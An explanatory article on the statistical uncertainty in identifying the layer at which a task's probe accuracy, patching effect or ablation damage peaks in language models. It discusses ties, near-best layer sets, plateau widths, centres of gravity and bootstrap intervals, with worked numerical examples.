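# Statistical uncertainty in the layer at which a task's information or effect peaks

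## What does it mean to say that a task peaks at a layer?

Large language models are neural networks that process text through a fixed sequence of steps called layers. A small model may have 16 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Researchers who study the inside of these networks often measure something at every layer and say that a task "peaks" at the layer where the measurement is highest. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports that in one 32-layer model, deception is easiest to detect at layer 12 and sycophancy (deferring to a user's false belief) at layer 19. Researchers use such differences as evidence that the network probably handles the two tasks in different places. Whether that follows depends on what they measured and how precisely they can locate each peak from their data.

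### Layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors in two stages. Attention moves information between token positions, and then a small network called an MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

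A layer makes its update by addition. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, each stage takes its input from the current vector and adds its output back in. This running vector is the residual stream. If $x_0$ is a token's starting vector and $u_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_\ell = x_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell$$

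So the state after layer 20 contains the original token plus the output of all twenty layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream once a layer has added it, unless a later layer deletes it. A measurement on $x_{20}$ may therefore detect information that layer 3 added, so it doesn't isolate what layer 20 did.

### Three ways to score a layer

A layer profile is a score for one task, measured at every layer of a network and read as a curve over depth. Three scores are common, and each measures something different.

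**Probe accuracy.** A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations at one layer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the general scheme: run the model on labelled examples, save the activations at layer $\ell$, and train a classifier $g_\ell$ on them. The score is its accuracy on $n$ held-out examples, ones that played no part in the training:

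$$\mathrm{Acc}(\ell) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[g_\ell\left(x_\ell^{(i)}\right) = y_i\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of example $i$, and the bracket is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) made such profiles for nine datasets and nine models, training a separate probe at each layer on 80 per cent of the data and testing it on the rest. The curves had quite different shapes. For true and false statements about cities, accuracy rose steeply in the lower layers and then stayed high. For two reasoning datasets, it peaked in the middle layers and then fell.

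Probe accuracy measures how well a probe of this type can read the property from the state at this layer. Belinkov's main complaint about how people interpret these results is that accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the property. A flexible probe may even score well by memorising its training examples, so researchers check for this with control tasks, whose labels are random. Many recent papers replace accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

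**Normalised patching effect.** *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as an intervention on the model that takes three runs. In the first, the model processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations. In the second, it processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one activation replaced by the saved clean one. If the answer moves back from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information that matters for the answer.

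To put a number on this, let $m$ measure how strongly the model favours the clean prompt's answer, usually as the logit of that answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Then

$$R(\ell) = \frac{m_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose $m$ is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 after a patch at layer 10. The patch has recovered 3 of the 6 lost units, so $R(10) = 0.5$. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* to study why models miscount letters. They paired a prompt about the number of a's in "apple" with one about the number of p's, and kept only pairs whose clean and corrupted values differed by more than 0.5, which keeps the denominator away from zero. Some of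 their patches gave negative scores, meaning the restored activation pushed the model further from the right answer.

The experimenter also has to choose a token position. Overwriting the residual stream at every position would restore the clean run completely at any layer, because all later layers would receive clean input. The profile would then be flat at 1. A patching profile therefore always shows whether restoring the state at a particular position or component restores the behaviour.

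**Ablation damage.** Ablation removes or overwrites part of the network's activations. The experimenter may set them to zero or to their average over a dataset, or may take out a whole layer. The score is the loss of accuracy $A$ on the task:

$$D(\ell) = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{ablated}}(\ell)$$

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed layers from several models and measured how much performance fell. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, on a task that consists of looking up stored key–value pairs, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.8, while removing a later one had almost no effect. In Qwen3-8B, on school mathematics problems, the large losses came from removing layers as far apart as 6, 23 and 35. Reporting only the peak, the layer with the largest loss, would leave out most of what that experiment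 found.

Ablation damage shows whether performance on the task drops when a part of the model is removed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns against treating this as the reverse of patching. Restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, removing one tests whether the behaviour needs it, and neither result implies the other. The methods also differ in what they act on, since a probe or patch on the residual stream uses the accumulated state $x_\ell$, while ablating a layer removes only that layer's own contribution, $u_\ell$. "At layer 12" can therefore refer to two different things in two papers, even when the model is the same.

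### The observed peak and the true peak

The peak layer is the layer with the highest score, which mathematicians write as an argmax. For a measured profile $\hat{s}(\ell)$, the observed peak is

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_\ell \hat{s}(\ell)$$

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, define their peak this way. They studied models that name a former office-holder when asked for the current one, but can give the newer name if the prompt mentions a date. At each layer, they patched in the state from the dated prompt and counted how often the answer flipped. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the flip rate was highest at layer 23, at 85 per cent.

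An argmax always returns a layer, even when the scores barely differ between layers. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception profile, layers 12 and 13 both reached an AUROC of 1.000. Deception "peaks at layer 12" rather than layer 13 only because they broke ties by taking the earliest layer.

Exact ties between layers are rare, but near-ties are fairly common, and sampling noise can then decide which layer scores highest. A probe with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, tested on 400 examples, has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so a layer whose true accuracy is one point below the best can easily come out ahead. Researchers usually test all layers on the same examples, which helps somewhat because it makes the errors of neighbouring layers similar. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the risk of picking the wrong layer as a reason for intervening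 at three layers instead of one, since "the single argmax can be dominated by one lucky spike".

The true peak is the layer with the highest expected score, that is, the highest average over many repeats of the experiment with fresh data:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{s}(\ell)\right]$$

The peak is "true" here only in the sense that it is free of sampling noise. It still depends on the model, the score, the type of probe and the set of prompts. Replacing a linear probe with a more flexible one may move the true peak, even if the model stays the same.

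### Relative depth

Layer 20 is near the top of a 24-layer model but only a quarter of the way up an 80-layer one. Researchers therefore compare networks of different depth using relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers, $\ell / L$. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) plot their profiles against relative depth in *Layer by Layer* for this reason.

A peak's relative depth depends on how a paper numbers the layers and where in each layer it reads the activations. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) counts layers backwards from the last one. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, counts forwards from 1 and takes the residual stream as it enters each layer. Manek probes for evaluation awareness, meaning information in the network that separates test prompts from real use, and the probe peaks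 at a relative depth of 0.021 in a 48-layer Qwen model. This is layer 1 under Manek's convention, so the peak lies in the token vectors before any layer has added anything to them, whereas most readers of "peaks at 2 per cent of depth" would probably picture very early processing.

Relative depth is also coarser in networks with fewer layers. One layer is 6 per cent of a 16-layer model and about 1 per cent of an 80-layer model, so the same gap in relative depth may be one layer in the first and five in the second.

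### Why researchers compare peaks

Some of the reasons are practical, since anyone who wants to monitor a model with a probe, edit what it has stored, or steer it (add a vector to the residual stream to change its behaviour) has to choose a layer, and a profile is the obvious guide. Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers gave better text representations than the final layer on nearly all of 32 tasks, and the best layer was often around the middle. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) places the best layer around 70 per cent of the way through Qwen3 models and near 50 per cent in Llama3 and Gemma3.

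For these purposes, an engineer can settle for a layer that works nearly as well as the best one, without knowing which layer is best. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by how well their activations separate two classes of example, then steers only at the top-ranked layer. Across models and behaviours, this recovered a median of 83 per cent of the improvement available at the best layer, with 5 steered runs instead of 110.

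The scientific use is more demanding, because there the location is itself the finding. The idea that different tasks belong to different depths goes back at least to work on BERT, an early transformer, which placed syntax in lower layers and meaning in higher ones, as *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) recounts. Recent claims follow the same pattern:

- Jin and colleagues conclude that models grasp simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers.
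- Song and colleagues place knowledge and retrieval in shallow layers, and say that reasoning relies heavily on deeper ones.
- Manek reports that the peak for evaluation awareness moves from late layers in smaller models to early layers in larger ones, in two model families. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 35 models, finds a median relative depth of 0.46.

### From two observed peaks to two places of processing

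Claims like these rest on two inferences, one statistical and one interpretive. Suppose an experiment finds that task A peaks at layer 12 and task B at layer 19. The statistical inference is that their true peaks, the ones a repeat with unlimited data would find, are also at different layers. The interpretive inference is that, because the true peaks are at different layers, the network does the work for A and B in different parts.

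*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) takes both steps explicitly. The study tested three small models on 100 prompt pairs for good news and 100 for bad news, such as acceptance to or rejection from a PhD programme. For each pair, Venkatesh patched every layer in turn and recorded the one with the largest effect. Good news peaked at 53 to 66 per cent of depth and bad news at 14 to 27 per cent, and a significance test on the two sets of peak layers gave p-values below one in a billion in every model. The paper takes such a systematic difference to indicate "distinct computational pathways". The p-values support only the statistical step. They make it very hard to attribute the gap to chance, at least for prompts like these, but they could be just as small if one shared mechanism produced both peaks and the patching score responded to it differently for good and bad news.

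Peak layers can be misinterpreted even when they are well apart. Bajwa and Poesio found that probes detected deception best at layer 12, sycophancy at 19 and high-stakes situations at 20, and suggested that more complex behaviours become readable later. They also looked for the five neighbouring layers at which steering most changed the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether a behaviour was present. These were layers 11 to 15 for deception and layers 6 to 10 for both sycophancy and high-stakes situations. Deception therefore comes first of the three by probing but last by steering.

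## Why does the best layer move when the profile is flat or broad, and what can be reported instead?

An experiment can measure the height of a peak precisely and still leave its position uncertain. *BLADE* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to predict, partway through a long chain of reasoning, whether a model has already written enough to answer correctly. Fu and colleagues ran their procedure, which automatically picks the four most useful layers, ten times on the same data with different random seeds. In Qwen3-8B the AUROC hardly changed between runs, at 0.871 with a standard deviation of 0.004, but the chosen layers changed almost completely. The overlap between runs, measured as the number of layers two sets share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.12. Two sets of four with one layer in common have an overlap of 0.14, and sets drawn at random from the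 model's 36 layers would average about 0.07.

Fu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy: the residual stream accumulates, so many combinations of layers carry much the same information. They therefore warn against treating the chosen layers as "a unique set of mechanistically critical layers". Only the random seed varied in their runs. In an ordinary layer profile, the choice of test items also adds noise, and a short calculation shows how much that noise can move the peak.

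### How often the worse layer looks better

Suppose an experimenter tests the probes at two layers, A and B, on the same $n$ items. Items that both probes get right, or both get wrong, do nothing to separate the layers, so the comparison depends entirely on the items where they disagree. Let $q$ be the share of such items and $\delta$ the true gap in accuracy in favour of A. On each item, A's score minus B's is +1, −1 or 0. The square of that difference is 1 when the probes disagree and 0 when they agree, so its variance is

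$$s^2 = q - \delta^2$$

and the standard error of the observed gap is $s/\sqrt{n}$. The probability that B, the worse layer, looks better is then approximately

$$P(\text{B looks better}) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Suppose the probes at layers A and B have true accuracies of 0.860 and 0.855 and disagree on 6 per cent of items. In a test set of 1,000, they will disagree on about 60 items, and on average A is right on 32.5 of those and B on 27.5. Chance can easily reverse a lead of five items. In the formula, $s$ is 0.245, the standard error is 0.0077, and the true gap of 0.005 is only 0.65 standard errors, so B looks better about 26 per cent of the time. (The approximation splits exact ties, which occur in about 4 per cent of experiments, evenly between the layers.) The gap would reach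 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, with roughly 9,200 items.

It is a mistake to treat the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets. The variances then add up, $0.860 \times 0.140 + 0.855 \times 0.145 = 0.244$, and the standard error doubles to 0.0156. On this calculation the worse layer scores higher 37 per cent of the time, and the gap needs about 37,600 items to reach significance. This assumes that the probes disagree on 24 per cent of items, as they would if their mistakes were unrelated. But probes at neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, because the states they read differ by only one update. Comparing two layers by checking whether their separate error bars overlap repeats the error. The correct calculation needs $q$, so a paper that publishes only one accuracy per layer leaves out a number that its readers need.

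### A broad peak

A real profile has many layers near the top. Imagine a 32-layer model whose true accuracy is 0.860 at layer 20 and falls by $0.0005\,d^2$ at a distance of $d$ layers in either direction. This is a clear peak by most standards, since accuracy drops to 0.79 at the last layer and 0.68 at the first. Near the top, though, it is almost flat. With the same 1,000 items, and the same 6 per cent disagreement for every pair, each layer has the following chance of outscoring the true peak:

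| Distance from the peak (layers) | True loss in accuracy | Chance of outscoring the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.0045 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.0080 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.0125 | 5% |
| 6 | 0.0180 | 1% |

The loss reaches 1.96 standard errors at a distance of 5.5 layers. An experimenter therefore can't reliably tell layer 20 from any layer between 15 and 25, about a third of the network. Layer 20 is the observed peak only if it scores higher than all of them at once, so some other layer will be the observed peak more often than any single row of the table suggests.

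More data help only slowly. The width of this band comes from setting the loss equal to the margin of error:

$$0.0005\,d^2 = 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The distance $d$ shrinks with the fourth root of $n$, so halving the band takes sixteen times as many items. Separating layer 20 from layer 21 would take about 920,000 items. Curvature matters much more than sample size here. With ten times the curvature, the original 1,000 items would narrow the band to one layer on each side.

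Assuming 6 per cent disagreement for every pair is a simplification, because adjacent layers usually disagree less than distant ones. If disagreement instead grows by one percentage point with each layer of distance, the band is still five layers on each side. Adjacent layers become easier to separate, but separating them still takes around 150,000 items.

Shared mistakes make the comparison between two layers more precise, but they also make the noise in a profile look like signal. Say the test items happen to suit layer 20 and push its measured accuracy 1 point above the true value. If the errors of adjacent layers have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further layer, then layers 19 and 21 will on average come out 0.9 points too high, and layers 15 and 25 about 0.6 points too high. These errors form a smooth hump centred on layer 20. The high neighbours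 are weak evidence that the peak is real, because they mostly reflect the same luck. Smoothing the curve won't remove the hump, since it averages away only noise that differs from one layer to the next. An error that all layers share equally shifts the whole curve up or down without moving the peak.

### Flat profiles and ties at the ceiling

When a profile is flat throughout, the peak can land almost anywhere. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) measured how strongly a probe's output correlates with the quality of a model's next-token predictions, after removing whatever the model's own confidence explains. Most models in its main comparison had their highest correlation in the middle or later layers. Llama 3.2 3B peaked at layer 0 and Llama 3.1 8B at layer 1, but these early peaks mean little. No layer in either model exceeded 0.12, and a note in the paper describes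 each peak as the "argmax of a flat profile". On separate test data, the 3B model's last layer, layer 27, had a higher correlation than layer 0 (0.104 against 0.088).

The same study has an even clearer example in two 24-layer Pythia models, one with 410 million parameters and the other with 1.4 billion. Both profiles stay near 0.10 at every depth, but the peak is at layer 2 in the smaller model and layer 17 in the larger one. Someone who saw only the peaks might wrongly conclude that the signal moves from 8 to 71 per cent of depth as the model grows.

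A profile can also be flat because several layers score perfectly. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small four-layer networks on Dyck languages, a standard task that requires tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In every architecture, probes for nesting depth reached an accuracy of 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer depended on the random seed. In Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, it was layer 2 for some seeds and layer 3 for others. Jiang's ablations gave quite different results at those two layers, and averaging them would have made the difference look like variation in the model itself.

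The misordering formula can't be used at the ceiling, because the probes agree on every item. One of the tied layers may well still be better than the others, since a probe that gets 1,000 out of 1,000 items right could have a true error rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent bound. Harder test items might reveal which layer is better. A score that accounts for the probe's confidence, such as average log loss, might also do so, although a different score also defines a different peak.

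Without such a test, researchers have to break ties arbitrarily, and their rules differ. Bajwa and Poesio take the earliest of the tied layers, as in their deception profile. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) takes the latest for its own layer-selection score. If every layer of a four-layer network ties, these rules put the peak at opposite ends. Comparing peaks from papers with different tie rules is therefore risky whenever the scores are near the ceiling, and it helps if a paper at least lists the tied layers.

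### Near-best layers

Since the top of a profile is often too flat to single out one layer, a natural alternative is to report all layers that come close. The near-best layers are those whose score lies within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the highest:

$$N_\varepsilon = \{\ell : \hat{s}(\ell) \ge \max_k \hat{s}(k) - \varepsilon\}$$

Batra and colleagues count a layer as near-best if it comes within 0.01 of the best layer. They probed 25 fairly small models on 13 datasets, which gave 617 layer profiles after averaging over seeds, and recorded the best layer and the earliest near-best layer for each profile. For one model, trained to repair corrupted text, the best layer in six runs on multiple-choice questions was typically 83 per cent of the way up the network. In all six runs, though, some layer in the first third was near-best, so it would be wrong to infer from the late peak that the information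 becomes readable only late.

In other cases, the near-best layers confirm that depth matters. For models trained to fill in masked words, Batra and colleagues found a near-best layer in the first third of the network in 60.4 per cent of classification runs, but in only 3.1 per cent of runs on semantic similarity, where the probe predicts how close two sentences are in meaning. This difference between tasks doesn't depend on which of several near-equal layers scored highest.

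Their study also shows how much the peak depends on pooling, a choice that papers often mention only in passing. A probe on a whole text needs a single vector, but a model produces one for every token. Mean pooling averages the vectors at all positions, while BERT-style models also allow using only the vector of CLS, a special token at the start of the text. With mean pooling, 61.1 per cent of profiles peaked in the first third of the network, while with CLS, 66.8 per cent peaked in the last third. Some of that contrast may come from the tasks, because Batra and colleagues used mean pooling only for classification and CLS for all four types of task. But the pattern also holds within classification, where the earliest near-best layer was in the first third in 83.2 per cent of mean-pooled runs and 20.6 per cent of CLS runs. More data would not remove this difference, since each pooling method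 has its own true peak.

A fixed tolerance identifies layers that are good enough in practice, but it doesn't account for noise, and its meaning depends on the number of items and the metric. In the example with 1,000 items, 0.01 is 1.3 standard errors of the difference between two layers. With 100 items it would be 0.4 standard errors, so the near-best set would exclude layers on very weak evidence. Batra and colleagues also apply the same 0.01 tolerance to accuracy on some tasks and to a rank correlation on others.

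Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, ties the tolerance to the noise instead. The study put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, and trained probes on the state just before the model began its answer. Each probe went through five-fold cross-validation, which means that the data are split into five parts and each part serves once as the test set. Kazei then reports every layer whose mean accuracy is within one standard deviation of the peak, where the standard deviation is the spread of the best layer's accuracy over the five folds:

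| What the probe predicts | Questions | Peak layer | Layers within one standard deviation | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the question concerns events after the model's training data end | 784 | 13 | 10–20 | 0.982 ± 0.005 |
| Whether the answer will be correct | 784 | 18 | 10–28 | 0.824 ± 0.031 |
| Whether the model will refuse or give a wrong answer | 549 | 28 | 16–28 | 0.894 ± 0.019 |
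| Whether the answer to an obscure question will be correct | 153 | 7 | 1–28 | 0.805 ± 0.063 |

We can't conclude anything about depth from the profile in the last row. Its peak is at layer 7, but the range covers the entire network, and Kazei says the peak is not a meaningful claim about any particular layer. The probe also did no better than a simple classifier that saw only the text of the question. Without the range, it would have looked as if correctness on obscure questions peaks earlier (layer 7) than correctness overall (layer 18).

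The rule uses the spread between folds, which measures how much accuracy varies from one fifth of the data to another, but the relevant uncertainty is in the difference between two layers on all the data. In the running example, folds of 200 items would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, three times the standard error of that difference, so the range would be wider than necessary. A standard deviation estimated from five folds is also rather unreliable. The tolerance was 6.3 points in the last row and 0.5 in the first, so the ranges reflect the size of the dataset as well as the shape of the profile. Kazei's range gives a rough idea of which layers remain plausible, but unlike a confidence set of layers, which is often built with the bootstrap, it has no stated probability of containing the true peak.

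Measuring down from the observed maximum has a further problem, because chance has usually raised the top layer's score and the maximum tends to be too high. An inflated maximum makes the threshold for "near-best" too strict, so good layers drop out of the set. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports how large the inflation can be in neural networks trained on electrical recordings of the brain. When the layer was chosen on validation data instead of the test data used for the final score, the reported peak fell by 0.034 on average over 36 comparisons, and by 0.191 in one. In nine of the 36, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output layer when chosen on test data but was clearly worse when chosen on validation data. Not all of the 0.034 is due to chance, since selection on validation data can also lead to a layer that really is worse. Even so, the fall is more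 than three times the tolerance that Batra and colleagues use.

Batra and colleagues also measured how much the score drops when the exact peak is missed. They built a selector that ranks layers by the geometry of their activations, without using labels. In 383 tests, it found the exact best layer 28.5 per cent of the time, and the layer it chose scored 1.8 points below the best one on average. Always using the final layer lost 3.0 points. Both losses are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the best layer in each test was chosen in hindsight.

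### The shallowest near-best layer and the width of the plateau

Some authors reduce the near-best set to a single number. When a single layer has to be named, Jiang takes the shallowest one within 0.5 percentage points of the maximum. This rule breaks ties reproducibly and suits an engineer who wants to discard as many of the upper layers as possible. The layer it selects is different from the onset, the first layer at which a signal appears. Finding the onset requires a comparison with chance, not with the maximum.

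The shallowest near-best layer underestimates the peak layer by design. In the invented 32-layer profile with its peak at layer 20, a tolerance of 0.005 gives layer 17, 0.01 gives layer 16 and 0.05 gives layer 10, even without noise. Noise can make the estimate earlier if an early layer scores well by chance, or later if the maximum is inflated. Two tasks with the same true peak can also differ on this measure if accuracy rises gradually for one and steeply for the other.

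The width of the plateau keeps more of the shape. Hossain and colleagues, who patched in the state from a dated prompt to correct outdated answers, count the unbroken run of layers around the peak whose effect is within 0.05 of it:

| Model | Layers | Peak layer | Plateau | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 23 | 22–27 | 6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 23 | 22–27 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 30 | 18–31 | 14 |
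| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 | 23–31 | 9 |

Mistral's plateau begins four layers earlier than those of the Qwen models, although its later peak makes it seem to respond to the patch later. Hossain and colleagues conclude that patching identifies a region of the network rather than one special layer. They also checked tolerances of 0.03 and 0.10 and found the widths stable, which suggests that the plateaus have steep edges. This check is worth copying because a width can reflect only the chosen tolerance. That happens in the invented profile, which has no edges and whose width grows from 9 layers at a tolerance of 0.01 to 21 at 0.05.

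### Centre of gravity

A different approach is to use the whole profile. The centre of gravity is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by its score:

$$C = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, w(\ell)}{\sum_\ell w(\ell)}$$

The weights $w(\ell)$ must not be negative, and for a probe the best choice is usually accuracy minus chance. The centre of gravity $C$ is much more stable than the argmax. Suppose that luck raises the measured accuracy at layer 25 of the invented profile by 0.015. Layer 25 then becomes the observed peak, so the argmax jumps by five layers, but $C$ moves by only about a hundredth of a layer.

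But the centre of gravity, though stable, isn't an estimate of the peak. The invented profile peaks at layer 20, but its centre of gravity is 17.5, because every layer has some weight and there are 19 layers below the peak and only 12 above it. A completely flat profile over 32 layers has a centre of gravity of exactly 16.5. Every repeat of the experiment would give a value close to that, and the agreement could easily be mistaken for evidence that the task belongs in the middle of the network.

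The centre of gravity also depends on the scale of the scores, whereas the argmax does not. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores preserves their order, so the same layer still has the highest score. But it can change their proportions, which determine the centre of gravity. For example, suppose a four-layer model has accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 on a task where chance is 0.5. The peak is layer 3 under any strictly increasing transformation. The centre of gravity is 2.63 with raw accuracies as weights, 2.90 after subtracting chance, and 3.10 after squaring those differences.

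In deeper networks, the choice of baseline can largely determine the centre of gravity. Suppose a probe scores 0.5, which is chance, at layers 1 to 27 of a 32-layer model and 0.9 at layers 28 to 32. The centre of gravity is layer 30 if chance is subtracted, but layer 18, where the probe is at chance, if raw accuracies are used. Two papers could report these different numbers for identical data, so a centre of gravity is hard to interpret unless the paper states its baseline and scale.

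Rescaling the score with an increasing function, such as the logarithm, is guaranteed to leave the best layer unchanged only if it is done after averaging over prompts. Suppose a patch at layer A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.9 on another, while a patch at layer B gives 0.69 on both. Layer A has the higher average probability, 0.70 against 0.69. But layer B has the higher average log-probability, −0.37 against −0.40, because the logarithm gives more weight to layer A's low probability on the first prompt. Changing the score from probability to log-probability can therefore move even the true peak.

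### When there are two peaks

All of these summaries assume that the good layers are in one place. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives an example where they may not be. The study probed each layer of a speech model for signs that a recording is fake and averaged the accuracy over several datasets. Layer 19 came first with 79.0 per cent, followed by layer 6 with 77.7, layer 17 with 76.5 and layer 7 with 76.4. The runner-up is thus 13 layers away from the winner. Here is how the summaries treat this profile and the invented one:

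| Summary | Invented profile, one broad peak | Speech model, two zones |
|---|---|---|
| Peak layer | 20 | 19 |
| Near-best layers, within 1.0 point | 16–24 | 19 |
| Near-best layers, within 1.5 points | 15–25 | 6 and 19 |
| Shallowest near-best layer, 1.0 point | 16 | 19 |
| Shallowest near-best layer, 1.5 points | 15 | 6 |
| Centre of gravity | 17.5 | 12.3 (top four layers only) |

A slightly larger tolerance moves the shallowest near-best layer by one layer for the single broad peak, but by 13 layers in the speech model, which has two separate zones of good layers. The speech model's centre of gravity falls between these zones, at a depth that contains none of the four best layers. The peak layer is a good layer, but reporting it alone leaves out the other zone, as would reporting a plateau width around layer 19. Only the near-best set includes both zones, and only if the tolerance is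 large enough.

When a profile has a single broad peak, noise moves the observed peak among neighbouring layers, and the average over many repeats estimates the true position reasonably well. When there are two separate peaks, noise can move the observed peak from one to the other. If the speech scores are treated as plain accuracies on 1,000 recordings, and layers 6 and 19 disagree on 15 per cent of them, the misordering formula implies that layer 6 would beat layer 19 in about 14 per cent of repeats. Most experiments would then report a late peak and a minority an early one, and averaging their results would give a layer between the two that hardly any of them had reported.

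Before reporting two peaks, though, one should check that the profile really dips between them. In the speech model, layer 11 reached 76.2 per cent, only 0.2 points behind layer 7, so the dip may be shallow. Better evidence for two peaks is that layers 6 and 19 stayed in the top four each time the researchers left out one of six datasets and ranked the layers again. But the best layer differed between datasets, so some kinds of fake may be easiest to detect around layer 6 and others around layer 19. Each dataset might then have a single peak, and the double peak would come from averaging. The simplest way to find out is to plot a separate profile for each dataset.

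## How is an interval for the peak layer built, and when does the bootstrap fail?

A near-best set gives a range of good layers, but no probability that the true peak is among them. The bootstrap can estimate that probability by drawing many new samples from the collected data and recording how much the peak moves. This usually works well for a mean or a correlation, but it can badly overstate the certainty of a maximum's location when several layers are nearly tied, as they usually are on a broad profile. A confidence set built by testing each layer separately avoids this problem but is often larger.

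### The bootstrap recipe

1. Store the results in a matrix with one row per test item and one column per layer. The entry is 1 if the probe at that layer gets the item right and 0 if it doesn't, so the column means are the layer profile.
2. Draw $n$ rows at random with replacement, where $n$ is the number of items. Some rows will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the column means of the new matrix and record which layer is highest.
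4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Report the share of resamples in which each layer came first. For a 95 per cent percentile interval, sort the recorded peaks by layer number and cut off 2.5 per cent at each end.

Step 2 has to draw whole rows so that every layer is scored on the same items. Drawing separately for each column would treat the layers as having separate test sets. That mistake doubled the standard error in the earlier two-layer example.

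The shares in step 5 are more informative than the interval, because a percentile interval is always a single unbroken run of layers. In the speech model with two good zones, the interval would run from layer 6 to layer 19 and include a dozen layers that are rarely the peak, whereas the shares would show two separate groups.

How ties are broken also affects the interval. Accuracies on $n$ items are multiples of $1/n$, so exact ties are fairly common in the resamples. Most software returns the first maximum it finds, which shifts the distribution towards early layers. Splitting each tie equally among the tied layers removes this bias. The bias is worst when accuracy is at the ceiling. If layers 2 and 3 both get every item right, they tie in every resample, and taking the first maximum always selects layer 2. The interval then has zero width, although the data contain no evidence that layer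 2 is better than layer 3.

### Refitting the probes

The procedure so far keeps the probes fixed, so it captures only the variation from sampling the test items. To include variation from the training data, the experimenter also has to resample the training items and refit the probe at every layer for each resample. Any tuning, such as choosing how strongly to regularise the probe, has to be repeated for each resample too.

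Refitting probes with cross-validation can inflate their scores. If an experimenter resamples the items and then splits the resample into five folds, copies of the same item can land in different folds, so a probe may be tested on an item it saw in training. The chance of this is about $1 - e^{-0.8}$, or 55 per cent, for each test item. A flexible probe can memorise those items and score too high. If memorising is easier at some layers than at others, the peak may also move. One fix is to assign every original item to a fold before resampling, so that all its copies stay together. Another is to test only on the items that the resample left out, about 37 per cent of the total.

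### Why near ties break the bootstrap

The standard theory of the bootstrap applies to statistics that change smoothly with the data, as a mean does. It doesn't cover an argmax, which stays at one layer while the scores shift and then jumps to another.

Take two layers, A and B, with exactly equal true accuracy. In repeats of the experiment each would come first half the time, so an ideal bootstrap would give each a share of 50 per cent. But in the observed data one of them is nearly always ahead by luck, and every resample comes from those data. If $\hat\delta$ is A's observed lead and $s/\sqrt{n}$ its standard error, A's share of the resamples is approximately

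$$P^*(\text{A first}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\hat\delta\sqrt{n}}{s}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ as before. When the true gap is zero, the quantity in brackets is itself a random draw from the standard bell curve, which makes A's share equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 per cent. In one experiment out of ten, one of two identical layers will win more than 95 per cent of the resamples. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the lucky lead and its standard error shrink at the same rate.

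When only two layers tie, a 95 per cent percentile interval leaves out each of them in just 2.5 per cent of experiments. This error rate rises quickly as more layers tie. With five tied layers whose errors are equally correlated, the interval leaves out the lowest-numbered layer in roughly one experiment in five, and the highest-numbered layer just as often.

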